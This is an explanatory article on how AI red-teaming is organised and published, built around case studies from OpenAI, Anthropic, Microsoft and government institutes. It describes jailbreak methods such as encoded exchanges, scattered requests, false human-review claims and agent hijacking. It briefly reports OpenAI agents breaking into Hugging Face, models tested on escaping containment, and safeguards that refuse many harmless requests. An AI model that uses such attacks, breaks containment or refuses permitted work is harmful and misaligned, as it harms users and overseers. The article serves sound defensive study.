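# Long-running and experimental AI red-teaming programmes: how they are organised and how they publish

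## What an AI red team does

AI red-teaming is structured adversarial testing of an AI system. People or programs look for harmful behaviour, dangerous capabilities or weaknesses, on behalf of the system's owner or with the owner's cooperation. The usual target is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that responds to written requests (prompts), or a product built on such a model. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes four steps: the organisers assemble a team and set its objectives, the team enters attack prompts it has written into the model, reviewers identify which attacks produced harmful output, and the developer acts on the findings and perhaps publishes them. Some teams go through these steps once, by a set end date, while others run a programme that continues across several versions of a system.

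Red-teamers change their prompts as they go and press harder where the model looks weak, whereas benchmark testers put the same list of prompts to every model and compare the scores. Red-team results are hard to compare, as Ofcom noted, because two teams will have used different attacks on different models.

### Origins in war games and computer security

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia's forces and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, used the same colours in its Cold War simulations, where red stood for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red-team units to guard against groupthink. Military red teams in this tradition attack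 plans, and a training centre at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans.

In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams, which imitate attackers, to test classified systems. In the 1990s organisations hired specialist "tiger teams" to do similar work. Computer security has since adopted written rules of engagement, explicit models of who the attacker is, and coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the party that can fix it, then publishes after an agreed period.

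Majumdar and colleagues think that AI developers have inherited too little of this. In their view, most AI red teams look for flaws in a model that already exists, and hardly anyone asks earlier questions, such as whether the problem needed AI at all or whom the system might work against. Their account of the history seems right, but it is less clear that one team should do both jobs, because testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge and criticising a product plan require different people.

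### What changed with AI

A flaw in ordinary software is often an isolated mistake in code that a person can read and correct with a small change. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that an AI model's failures, by contrast, may appear only in rare situations that nobody predicted. They add that testers mostly see the model's inputs and outputs, so they often cannot tell why a failure happened or whether a fix has addressed its cause.

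A model's behaviour can also vary between attempts, so that it refuses a request once and complies the next time. A single attempt is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave. If an attack works on one attempt in fifty, a tester who makes ten independent attempts has about an 82 per cent chance of never seeing it work, while someone who uses a script to make many more attempts will find it easily. For this reason, Sinha and colleagues recommend randomised tests and varied conditions.

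Some flaws have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a classifier mislabels them, for more than a decade with little progress on a cure. Computer security has a few such flaws, including Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors. Engineers deal with these by blocking known exploits, making attacks harder to carry out and layering defences. Sinha and colleagues suggest the same approach for AI. They would record the general weakness as a class and each working attack as an instance of it, and would avoid building products whose security depends on the model being perfect.

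An AI red team also has to consider a wider range of harms than a conventional security team, which worries chiefly about damage to the organisation that owns the system. A model might harm a user in distress or help somebody attack a stranger, so the team may need psychologists or virologists as well as programmers.

### Capabilities, safeguards and the product

People use "red-teaming" for tests of three different things, and a result about one may be very weak evidence about the others.

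Some teams try to find out what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, a paper from an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, describes how Anthropic did this in 2023. Over six months, the company spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts, who tested whether its model could help someone cause biological harm. Because a model's refusals hide what it is capable of, Anthropic taught the experts how to get past them and gave them an interface without the monitoring that covers its public products. The experts found that the model sometimes produced detailed, accurate knowledge at an expert level, though not often in most of the areas they studied.

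Safeguards are measures a developer adds to prevent misuse, such as refusal training, filters and account monitoring. A red team tests them by leaving them on and trying to get past them. Ofcom gives the example of a content filter that fails when the user deliberately misspells words. Attacks can also be gradual. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real use, where a user can shift the context of a conversation bit by bit.

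A benchmark from October 2026 tested both the capabilities of AI models and their safeguards, which a developer could improve separately. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which Scale AI developed with US government testers. Scale ran it on roughly 30 models. Typical accuracy, the measure of capability, was about 50 per cent, and the best models reached about 67 per cent. The safeguards were limited in that models which had flagged a question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases.

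The remaining target is the product around the model: the software, accounts, data stores and network connections. Sinha and colleagues point out that attackers go after whichever part is weakest, whether or not it is AI. They draw on 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional security teams. None of the security papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning a system or analysing its vulnerabilities as security teams do. Company teams may do such work without publishing it, but the gap in the literature still supports the proposal by Sinha and colleagues to treat AI red-teaming as a branch of security work. Opponents reply that AI is different in kind, and that a borrowed structure would hold the field back while it is changing so fast.

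Product security now includes containing the model itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since rebuilt its research systems to cut training off from the live internet. It reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it continuously tests these boundaries by having teams of its strongest models try to escape them.

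### Two definitions

The Frontier Model Forum defines red-teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems and products to identify "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". The definition doesn't specify who does the probing or whether they must act as an adversary would. The Forum adds that the process is iterative, with new evaluations after each round of mitigation, but it sets no minimum amount of testing, so a week of prompting by the developer's own staff could qualify.

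The other definition that writers often cite comes from the US government's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort" that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, in many cases with the developers' help and in a controlled setting. Under this definition, dedicated teams using adversarial methods perform the testing "most often". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy observed that this is broader than the usual meaning in security, since it does not strictly require adversarial attacks. The definition also fits capability testing awkwardly. A model that answers virology questions like an expert is working as designed, so testing for that ability counts as red-teaming only because the order includes potential misuse among the things a team may look for. The definition could cover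 both the developer's own employees and outside testers.

Neither definition specifies how long the testing lasts or whether anyone outside the company sees the results. Another part of the order required developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models) to red-team them and share what they found, according to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revoked order's definition is still used as a reference but has no legal force. In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to disclose what adversarial testing they do.

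### Who does the testing

Developers' own staff do much of the red-teaming. They know the system and have full access to it, but they answer to the company that wants to release it. An in-house team can be large. Microsoft drew more than 50 people from law, policy, engineering, security and other fields to test Bing Chat, its first product built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Some testing is also automated. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Google DeepMind researchers had one language model write about 500,000 opening questions to look for offensive replies from another, and a third automated system scored the answers.

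Developers bring in outside experts for knowledge that their staff lack. For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited 41 researchers and professionals in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education. For the later GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 external testers who together spoke 45 languages, according to its account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

Governments also test AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, examines what models can do and how well their safeguards work. Its US counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was long known as CAISI and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the US centre's agreements with developers as voluntary, covering tests before release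 for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 continues this voluntary approach. It provides for government access to the most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before their release to trusted partners, and expressly says it does not create a mandatory licence, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

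Testing that depends on developers' consent is fragile. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports in September that the UK institute would not get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The US centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026).

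Independent evaluators, some of them non-profits, form another group. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four of them (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access inside the company to source code, training data and checkpoints. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved partway through training. An outsider who works inside a developer on such terms is called an embedded evaluator. The developer still grants the access, and the Associated Press notes that it can restrict it.

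Members of the public take part mainly at organised events. The best known, held at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, was the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Singh and colleagues, who observed three public events and interviewed 26 people, concluded that such events teach participants how models fail. But the public can test only systems that companies have already built, and has no direct say in those still under development.

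### From early model to deployed product

Red teams can keep testing a model as it moves towards release, as they did with GPT-4. OpenAI began recruiting experts in August 2022 and gave them early versions of the model, then versions with safeguards still in development. Microsoft learned of the model that October, and more than 20 of its specialists tested it without Microsoft's own protections to find as many kinds of failure as they could. As Bing Chat matured, a larger team tested it in weekly sprints and passed the results to the people building the protections. This team found risks that the earlier testing had not identified. Microsoft concluded that it had to test both the model and the product repeatedly, because many risks depend on the application.

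OpenAI now treats internal deployment, when its employees use a model for practical work, as a separate stage between research and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A few years ago, the release date was the obvious deadline for a red team. Models that can act on their own may cause harm earlier, during training or while only the developer's staff are using them. Testing is also needed after release, because controlled tests never quite reproduce what real users do.

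### System cards and capability thresholds

Developers report some red-team results in a system card, a document published with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. The GPT-4 system card summarised the findings of OpenAI's 41 experts, and the company acknowledged that the exercise was qualitative and did not cover every possible risk. A system card gives the developer's account of what the testers found, which is usually shorter than the testers' own.

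The other document is a developer's safety policy, which may contain capability thresholds. These are levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which the developer promises particular protections. In 2023 the UK government described the practice as committing to specific mitigations at each threshold and being prepared to pause if they are not in place. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it requires such safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI first placed a model at Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. The company meant that the model, Astra, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them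 without a person guiding each step, given the right tools and access.

Under such a policy, a company uses red-team evidence to decide which level a model has reached and to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient. If testers get the model to do the dangerous thing, or break a safeguard, that is close to proof that the model has the ability or that the safeguard is inadequate. If they fail, the model may lack the ability or the safeguard may be sound, but the testers may also have had too little time, skill or access.

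These policies began as voluntary promises, and legislators have started to build on them. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act.

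## Short engagements and standing programmes

In 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI), as the two governments' testing bodies were then called, had access for a limited period to an upgraded version of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the company released it on 22 October. Each institute ran its own tests of the model's abilities in biology, cyber attacks and software development, and of how well its safeguards worked.

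According to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), staff first ran trial versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks and checked the results for anything in the set-up that might be limiting the model's performance. They adjusted the prompts and the software environment, ran the full tests, then checked the results and wrote them up. Anthropic received the initial findings before the model's release, and the institutes published the report four weeks after the release. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), this was the first time the two institutes had shared results from parallel tests of an unreleased model.

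The clearest result was that the model complied with most harmful requests when US AISI used variants of publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. The capability results were less decisive. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the model solved 13 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, one fewer than the best comparison model. UK AISI didn't publish its biology findings. Both institutes called the results preliminary and expected users to find more ways past the safeguards. They thought that longer testing, with more resources and some monitoring of the released model, would support firmer conclusions.

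### Five features that separate the two

The joint test was an engagement, meaning a single red-teaming exercise with a fixed target, scope and end date. A programme keeps its people, tools and findings from one round to the next. Engagements and programmes differ in five ways.

| Feature | Engagement | Programme |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One version of a system | Successive versions, including those the developer changed because of earlier findings |
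| Fixes | The developer makes them after the testers have left | The testers attack the repaired system |
| Knowledge | Mostly leaves with the testers | Staff, tools and a record of past attacks pass to the next round |
| Stopping | A release date, contract or budget sets the end in advance | Someone decides after each round, in light of the results |
| Deliverable | A report on one version | Reports on each version, plus tests that others can run again |

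In most of these respects, the joint test was a short engagement. The institutes examined one pre-release version and warned that an updated one might give different results. They stopped when their access ended. They delivered a report, with a disclaimer that it should not be read as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release. The report describes no retest of anything Anthropic fixed. The exception is that knowledge carried over from earlier work. UK AISI brought an attack it had already developed against the previous version of the model, and US AISI used it too.

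Retesting fixes is probably the most telling of the five, because a team can keep its staff and tools for years and still take only a first look at each system. Carrying knowledge over is easier, since software can do some of it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends turning every attack that testers discover into an automated regression test that each new version must pass before release, because a system that passed at launch may fail after a model upgrade. These tests preserve what testers learned even if they leave, but cover only attacks that somebody has already thought of.

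A series of engagements is not necessarily a programme. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) issued a second joint report, on OpenAI's o1 model. It covered biology, cyber and software abilities but not safeguards, and the model came from a different company, so the report couldn't show whether anyone had fixed the problems found in the first test. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI has evaluated leading models since November 2023. It can reuse its methods in later tests, but it needs further access from the same developer to retest a fix.

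### Months, hours and cycles

People call red-teaming "long-running" when it lasts many months, takes many hours of work, or goes through many test-fix-retest cycles, in which testers report a flaw, the developer changes the system and the testers check the change. A project can be long by one measure and short by another.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed six well-known exercises. Two involved six to seven months of red-teaming before a model's release. In the exercises that used crowdworkers or members of the public, people spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task. Short sessions can still produce a lot of material (one crowdworker project published 38,961 attacks), but they don't give participants time to follow up a difficult idea.

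Experts spent about 150 hours over six months on Anthropic's 2023 biology project. That is about six hours a week, or four weeks of full-time work for one person. According to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), the experts started by working out which information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate it would need to be. The team also developed quantitative tests of the model's abilities.

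During the project, Anthropic also found that changes to training reduced harmful outputs, and that filters made it harder to extract the chain of expert-level details an attacker would need. It put these measures into its public model. In its account of the project, Anthropic doesn't say whether the experts came back to attack the model after these changes. Feffer and colleagues class the project as a single round of red-teaming.

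Judged by the five features, this was a long engagement, though Anthropic meant it to become a standing programme. The company wanted a repeatable method and planned to rerun some experiments on future models. By the end, it had more experiments it wanted to run than at the start, had forecast how soon the risk would grow, and was hiring a team to continue the work.

### A permanent team and a standing pool

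Microsoft has had a dedicated AI red team since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45 per cent of the products were apps and features, 24 per cent were models, 16 per cent were plugins and 15 per cent were copilots, which are assistants built into other software. So about three-quarters of the products were systems with a model inside them.

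Individually, many of these operations look like engagements. The team asks what harm a particular product could do, works backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it, and reports the weaknesses it finds to the product's own staff, who are responsible for fixing them. But a lot carries over from one operation to the next. The team has built PyRIT, a software tool that generates attacks and scores the replies, and it describes every attack in the same terms. When existing tests don't cover a kind of harm, the team helps define the harm and writes new tests for it. In one operation, the team connected a language model to speech software to test whether it could run a telephone-style scam from start to finish.

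Retesting seems to vary from product to product. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through repeated rounds of attack and repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that a video-processing service updated an outdated component and isolated it from the network, but they don't mention a second attack. The published totals don't show how many of the 100 products the team tested more than once. So although Microsoft's red team is a standing programme, any given product may have had only a short engagement.

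The team's age is also a poor guide to how much testing it has done. Microsoft reported 67 operations in 2024 alone, according to the technology news site DIGIT. If Microsoft counted operations the same way both times, most of the work since 2021 took place in that year. The company has since expanded its programme. SecurityBrief US describes RAMPART, a Microsoft system that turns red-team findings into repeatable tests. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) announces an alliance with 18 universities on six continents, which should bring in people who don't already share the permanent team's habits.

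OpenAI's standing pool of outside experts is harder to classify, because for most members it probably amounts to an occasional short engagement. The company set up the pool in 2023 as an alternative to "one-off engagements" before major releases. According to OpenAI's *Red Teaming Network* (2023), a member might give as few as five to ten hours in a year. OpenAI chooses members for each project by expertise and looks for new perspectives in later projects, so the person who finds a flaw may well not test the next version. Members can discuss general practice with one another between projects, but they do the testing under non-disclosure agreements.

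OpenAI's own staff provide the continuity. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines the unit of work, a "campaign", as an effort to test a particular model, system or issue within a set scope. Staff usually choose the first areas to examine, decide which version of the model the testers will see, and ask them to record what they find in a standard format. An early version without safeguards can reveal a model's underlying abilities, but the findings may be out of date by the time the model is released. Testers of the released product face every protection that users face, but by then the product is already in use.

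OpenAI then tries to reuse the findings. Testers of its image generator DALL-E 3 found gaps in the protections against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. Staff had GPT-4 write more prompts like some of the testers' and used the enlarged set to check automatically whether the system refused or adequately rewrote requests that broke the rules. For GPT-4o, external testers worked over several months and received new snapshots of the model as its training and safeguards progressed, according to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

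This gives OpenAI a changing target and a way to keep what it learns, which are two marks of a programme. Outsiders have a harder time telling how consistently the company retests its fixes. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety*, a Tech Policy Press commentary on a later challenge, called on OpenAI to explain in more detail how it acts on red teams' findings.

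### How likely testers are to find a flaw

Extra hours of testing raise the chance of finding a flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that each hour of skilled effort has a 1 per cent chance of exposing a particular flaw in a model. One person working a 40-hour week would have about a 33 per cent chance of finding it (1 − 0.99^40). With 150 hours, roughly what Anthropic spent with its biology experts, the chance rises to about 78 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take about 300 hours.

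Testers often find nothing and want to know how easy a flaw could still be to find. If the chance of finding it in any one hour is p, the chance of going n hours without finding it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is a 95 per cent upper bound on p. If p were higher than 3/n, testers would go n hours without finding the flaw less than one time in twenty.

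After 40 hours without a finding, the bound is 7.5 per cent per hour, so the team can't rule out a flaw that a similarly skilled attacker would find in about 13 hours on average. After 150 hours without a finding, it is 2 per cent, or one discovery every 50 hours. Neither result is very reassuring for a product with millions of users. If a flaw takes 5,000 hours to find on average, a 150-hour engagement has about a 3 per cent chance of finding it, while users who together spend 10,000 hours trying have about an 86 per cent chance.

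All of this assumes that every hour has the same chance of success, regardless of what happened earlier. Real testing differs in at least three ways.

Hours of testing aren't independent. Feffer and colleagues found that some testers with limited time kept probing the same area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there, so they learned much less in their tenth hour than in their first. If each hour independently had a 1 per cent chance of exposing a flaw, a team would have a 78 per cent chance of finding it in 150 hours. But suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the team's whole approach cannot expose the flaw, and that otherwise each hour has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it. The average is still 1 per cent an hour, but the chance of finding the flaw in 150 hours falls to about 48 per cent, and it can never exceed 50 per cent however long the team continues.

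Testers also need time to learn. Anthropic estimated that experts in a subject and experts in language models would together need more than 100 hours with a model to understand its true capabilities, partly because the subject experts may have to learn how to jailbreak it. If the first 20 hours are spent only on learning, and every later hour has the original 1 per cent chance of finding the flaw, a 40-hour engagement finds it 18 per cent of the time instead of 33 per cent. The 150-hour project's chance falls only from 78 per cent to 73 per cent. A programme that keeps its testers goes through much of this learning once, whereas each new team has to repeat it.

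The third difficulty is that the model changes. In the joint government test, attacks carried over unevenly from the earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the new one. UK AISI had tuned one attack on the earlier version, where it got a harmful answer to 98.7 per cent of the requests in a public test set at the first attempt. Unaltered, the attack succeeded on 77.8 per cent of them at the first attempt on the new version, and on 97.8 per cent within five attempts. Another attack's success rate rose from 25.0 per cent on the old version to 35.7 per cent on the new one. A third attack's success rate within 20 attempts fell from 53 per cent to 19 per cent. US AISI and UK AISI caution that when an attack tuned on the old version does worse on the new one, the attack may have transferred badly, and the new model may be no harder to break.

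Hours spent on different versions therefore can't simply be added together. If a team spends 75 empty hours on one version and 75 on the next, and the second version is different enough, only the last 75 hours count and the bound is 4 per cent, not the 2 per cent that 150 hours would give. A programme can report a large total of hours even if it has tested the current version only lightly.

### What short engagements do better

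Long testing matters most for flaws that are hard to find. If each hour of testing has a 10 per cent chance of exposing a flaw, a 40-hour test will expose it more than 98 per cent of the time. Many safeguards have had flaws this easy to find. A longer project would have added little to the two institutes' finding that known jailbreaks worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Short engagements are also cheaper, because a permanent team costs money even when it has nothing urgent to test. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that external red-teaming like OpenAI's takes a lot of time and money, and that organisations with fewer resources may be unable to do it at scale. It is hard to say how much cheaper short engagements are, because none of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed published its full costs.

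A new team may also notice what the old one has stopped looking for. In the example where a team has a 50 per cent chance of being blind to the flaw, one team with 150 hours finds it about 48 per cent of the time, while two teams with 75 hours each find it about 63 per cent of the time, provided their blind spots are unrelated. This is the best argument for repeated short engagements over one long one, and a reason to hire the second team from a different background. The argument is weaker if each new team has to spend much of its time learning how the model works.

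Finally, a short engagement can give a clear answer before a release decision. Whoever approves the release needs to know what testers found in that version, and a team that is always partway through its next round may not have an answer ready. The joint test had a named version and a deadline, and Anthropic had the initial findings before it released the model. A standing programme can do the same by scheduling an engagement on the near-final version and giving the testers every attack that worked on the previous one.

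## Testing, fixing and testing again

In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking the safeguards that OpenAI was building against biological misuse of its models. The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, but wasn't tied to either launch. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this work and a separate project with the US institute, by then renamed CAISI. On the same day, 12 September, Anthropic published an account of its own work with both bodies, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

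### Agreeing the threat and the access

Before testing starts, the developer and the testers agree which attacks worry them most. For the safeguards against misuse, both companies worried most about the universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer most harmful questions on a subject. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that making a weapon takes many steps and an untrained person can't check the model's answers, so that person would need a method that works reliably on nearly every question.

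The developer then decides what access to give the testers. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that testers could attack others separately, and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. Anthropic gave the government testers models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, details of the safeguards' design, and a record of known flaws. It also showed them the scores its filters gave each attempt, which helped them refine their attacks.

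Real attackers don't have this access, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder to find without it. Generous access therefore makes testing faster, but the number of flaws testers find with it is a poor guide to how many an outsider would find.

A cycle can stall before testing begins because testers depend on the developer for access. OpenAI had to do custom engineering to provide it, and a developer that gives access voluntarily can also withdraw it, as Kelly reported both companies might.

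### Testing and ranking

CAISI's project shows why testers shouldn't rank a flaw before checking whether it can be combined with others. Its target was ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released product. It found two security flaws and at first thought that neither was useful to an attacker, because other protections blocked it. After more analysis, it combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

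Testers usually propose how serious a finding is, and the developer's staff decide what to do about it. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, which OpenAI sorted for repair. When many people submit attacks, developers often use a language model for some of the grading, and it makes mistakes. In Anthropic's bounty for attacks on its filters, participants raised their scores by getting the model under test to write very long answers, many of which were less useful to an attacker than the scores suggested. Sorting reports takes expert time, and a backlog can build up while the system keeps changing.

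### Patching or redesigning

The product's engineers, or the staff who train its safeguards, make the repairs. CAISI found two flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. OpenAI gives no repair times for UK AISI's reports. Some of these reports exposed gaps in the product's configuration that could let harmful content through unchecked. Others led OpenAI to change how it enforced its policies or to retrain its filters.

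Anthropic lists five examples of what the government testers found, but doesn't give a total or say how long any repairs took. It patched one group of flaws, in which a false claim that a person had reviewed the content could get an attack past the filters. The testers also found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges in an encoded form. Anthropic redesigned the safeguard in response, because a patch would have blocked that attack but left similar ones working.

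*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic redesigned its Constitutional Classifiers after attackers got past them. These classifiers are filters built from language models. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, has a model generate examples of each, and trains the filters on them. In the original design, one filter checked the user's request and another checked the reply. Attackers got past them by scattering a request through harmless text, or by having the model reply in terms that looked innocent without the request. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single filter that checks the reply together with the request.

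The new filter cost about 50 per cent more to run, and added running costs are a common reason fixes stall. A stricter safeguard may also refuse more harmless requests. The red team usually doesn't have to answer for either problem, but the product team does, so it may prefer a narrow patch even if the red team wants a redesign.

### Retesting and keeping the check

After a fix, testers should repeat the original attack, try variations on it, and then look for new ways in, because repeating the original shows only that the patch works against that attack. OpenAI and UK AISI staff met roughly once a week, and OpenAI built special test configurations in response to what UK AISI found. Anthropic was in daily contact with the government testers during critical phases. By the end of the period of rapid changes, UK AISI thought OpenAI's safeguards were substantially stronger. It could still find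 universal attacks, but developing them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

Retesting is probably the easiest step to skip. By the time a fix is ready, the product may already be out and the testers may be working on the next one.

The developer then turns the finding into a repeatable test, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 3. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes a method in which experts probe the model by hand until they know which approaches work, and a language model then writes hundreds or thousands of variations. OpenAI also used UK AISI's universal jailbreaks to improve its monitors and measure the improvement.

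These tests become less useful if developers train against them for too long. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a developer who relies only on synthetic tests can end up tuning its safeguards to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular testing by people as well. Someone also has to be responsible for the tests and run them on the next version, which is easy to neglect when a different team builds it.

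### Microsoft's break-fix rounds

Microsoft ran the whole cycle in-house for Phi-3, a family of small language models that it began releasing in April 2024. According to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), one team trained the models to respond safely, ran standard tests and picked the most promising versions. Microsoft's red team, which worked independently of the training team, then attacked those versions. It played both an ordinary user who asks directly for harmful content and a somewhat more skilled one who uses well-known tricks. The training team turned the problems the red team found into new training examples, and the company repeated the process several times.

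To measure the effect, Microsoft ran prompts from the red team on the models before and after these rounds. Harmful content fell by 75 per cent on average. This is good evidence that the models improved on the problems the red team had found, but weaker evidence about other problems, since Microsoft had trained the models on examples aimed at those findings. Microsoft also had no comparison model with the same amount of safety training but without the red team's findings, so the result can't show how much the red team contributed.

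The models still refused many harmless requests. On a public test, Phi-3-small refused 96.5 per cent of the harmful prompts and 26.4 per cent of the harmless ones. The cycle had not removed every flaw either. When Microsoft released Phi-3.5 in August 2024, the red team tested one of the models in English, Chinese, Dutch and Spanish. A role-playing attack spread over several messages produced harmful content in all four languages.

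The next generation, Phi-4, needed more rounds of testing and fixing. The red team spent two weeks testing it and found that it behaved much like Phi-3, according to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024). The team also found several risky behaviours, which Microsoft addressed with further training. Attack strings the team had generated using a Phi-3 model didn't work on Phi-4. In May 2026, UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes testing safeguards, which should add outside testers to this largely internal process.

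### Anthropic's classifier bounties

Anthropic has tested successive versions of its filters through bounties, in which it pays outsiders for attacks that work. For the first, it invited 405 people and offered them up to $15,000 to get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. About 183 of them actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported hours.

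Participants sent in 113 reports and earned $95,000 in total, but no report showed the model answering all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, which makes this result less impressive. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to an error in the surrounding software. The filter had correctly flagged the harmful text, but the software let through up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) before stopping.

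*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public test in which Anthropic put a model protected by filters online for a week in February 2025 and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people had done so by the end, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000. Anthropic left the filters unchanged throughout, so this was a single round of testing, and any repairs were left for later versions.

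The company then opened another bounty for filters it had not yet released, which it announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Cunningham and colleagues compare four successive designs that people attacked through the company's bounties. They count an attack as a high-risk flaw if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

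| Design | Attack queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One filter reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Cheap filter, with a stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Cheap check of the model's internal activity, with a stronger filter for suspicious cases | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design. They found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. The filters cost about 3.5 per cent as much to run as the first design and refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic. Anthropic made the last two designs largely to save money. A safeguard needs retesting after any substantial change, even one unrelated to a reported flaw.

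The flaw rate fell by almost three-quarters from the first design to the last, but the numbers are small. If the last design had been as easy to break as the first, testers would have found about 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 queries. They would have had about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none, assuming that each query had the same independent chance of success. Anthropic also replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards after testing the second design. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the third design, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The filters probably improved, but the table gives only a rough idea of how much.

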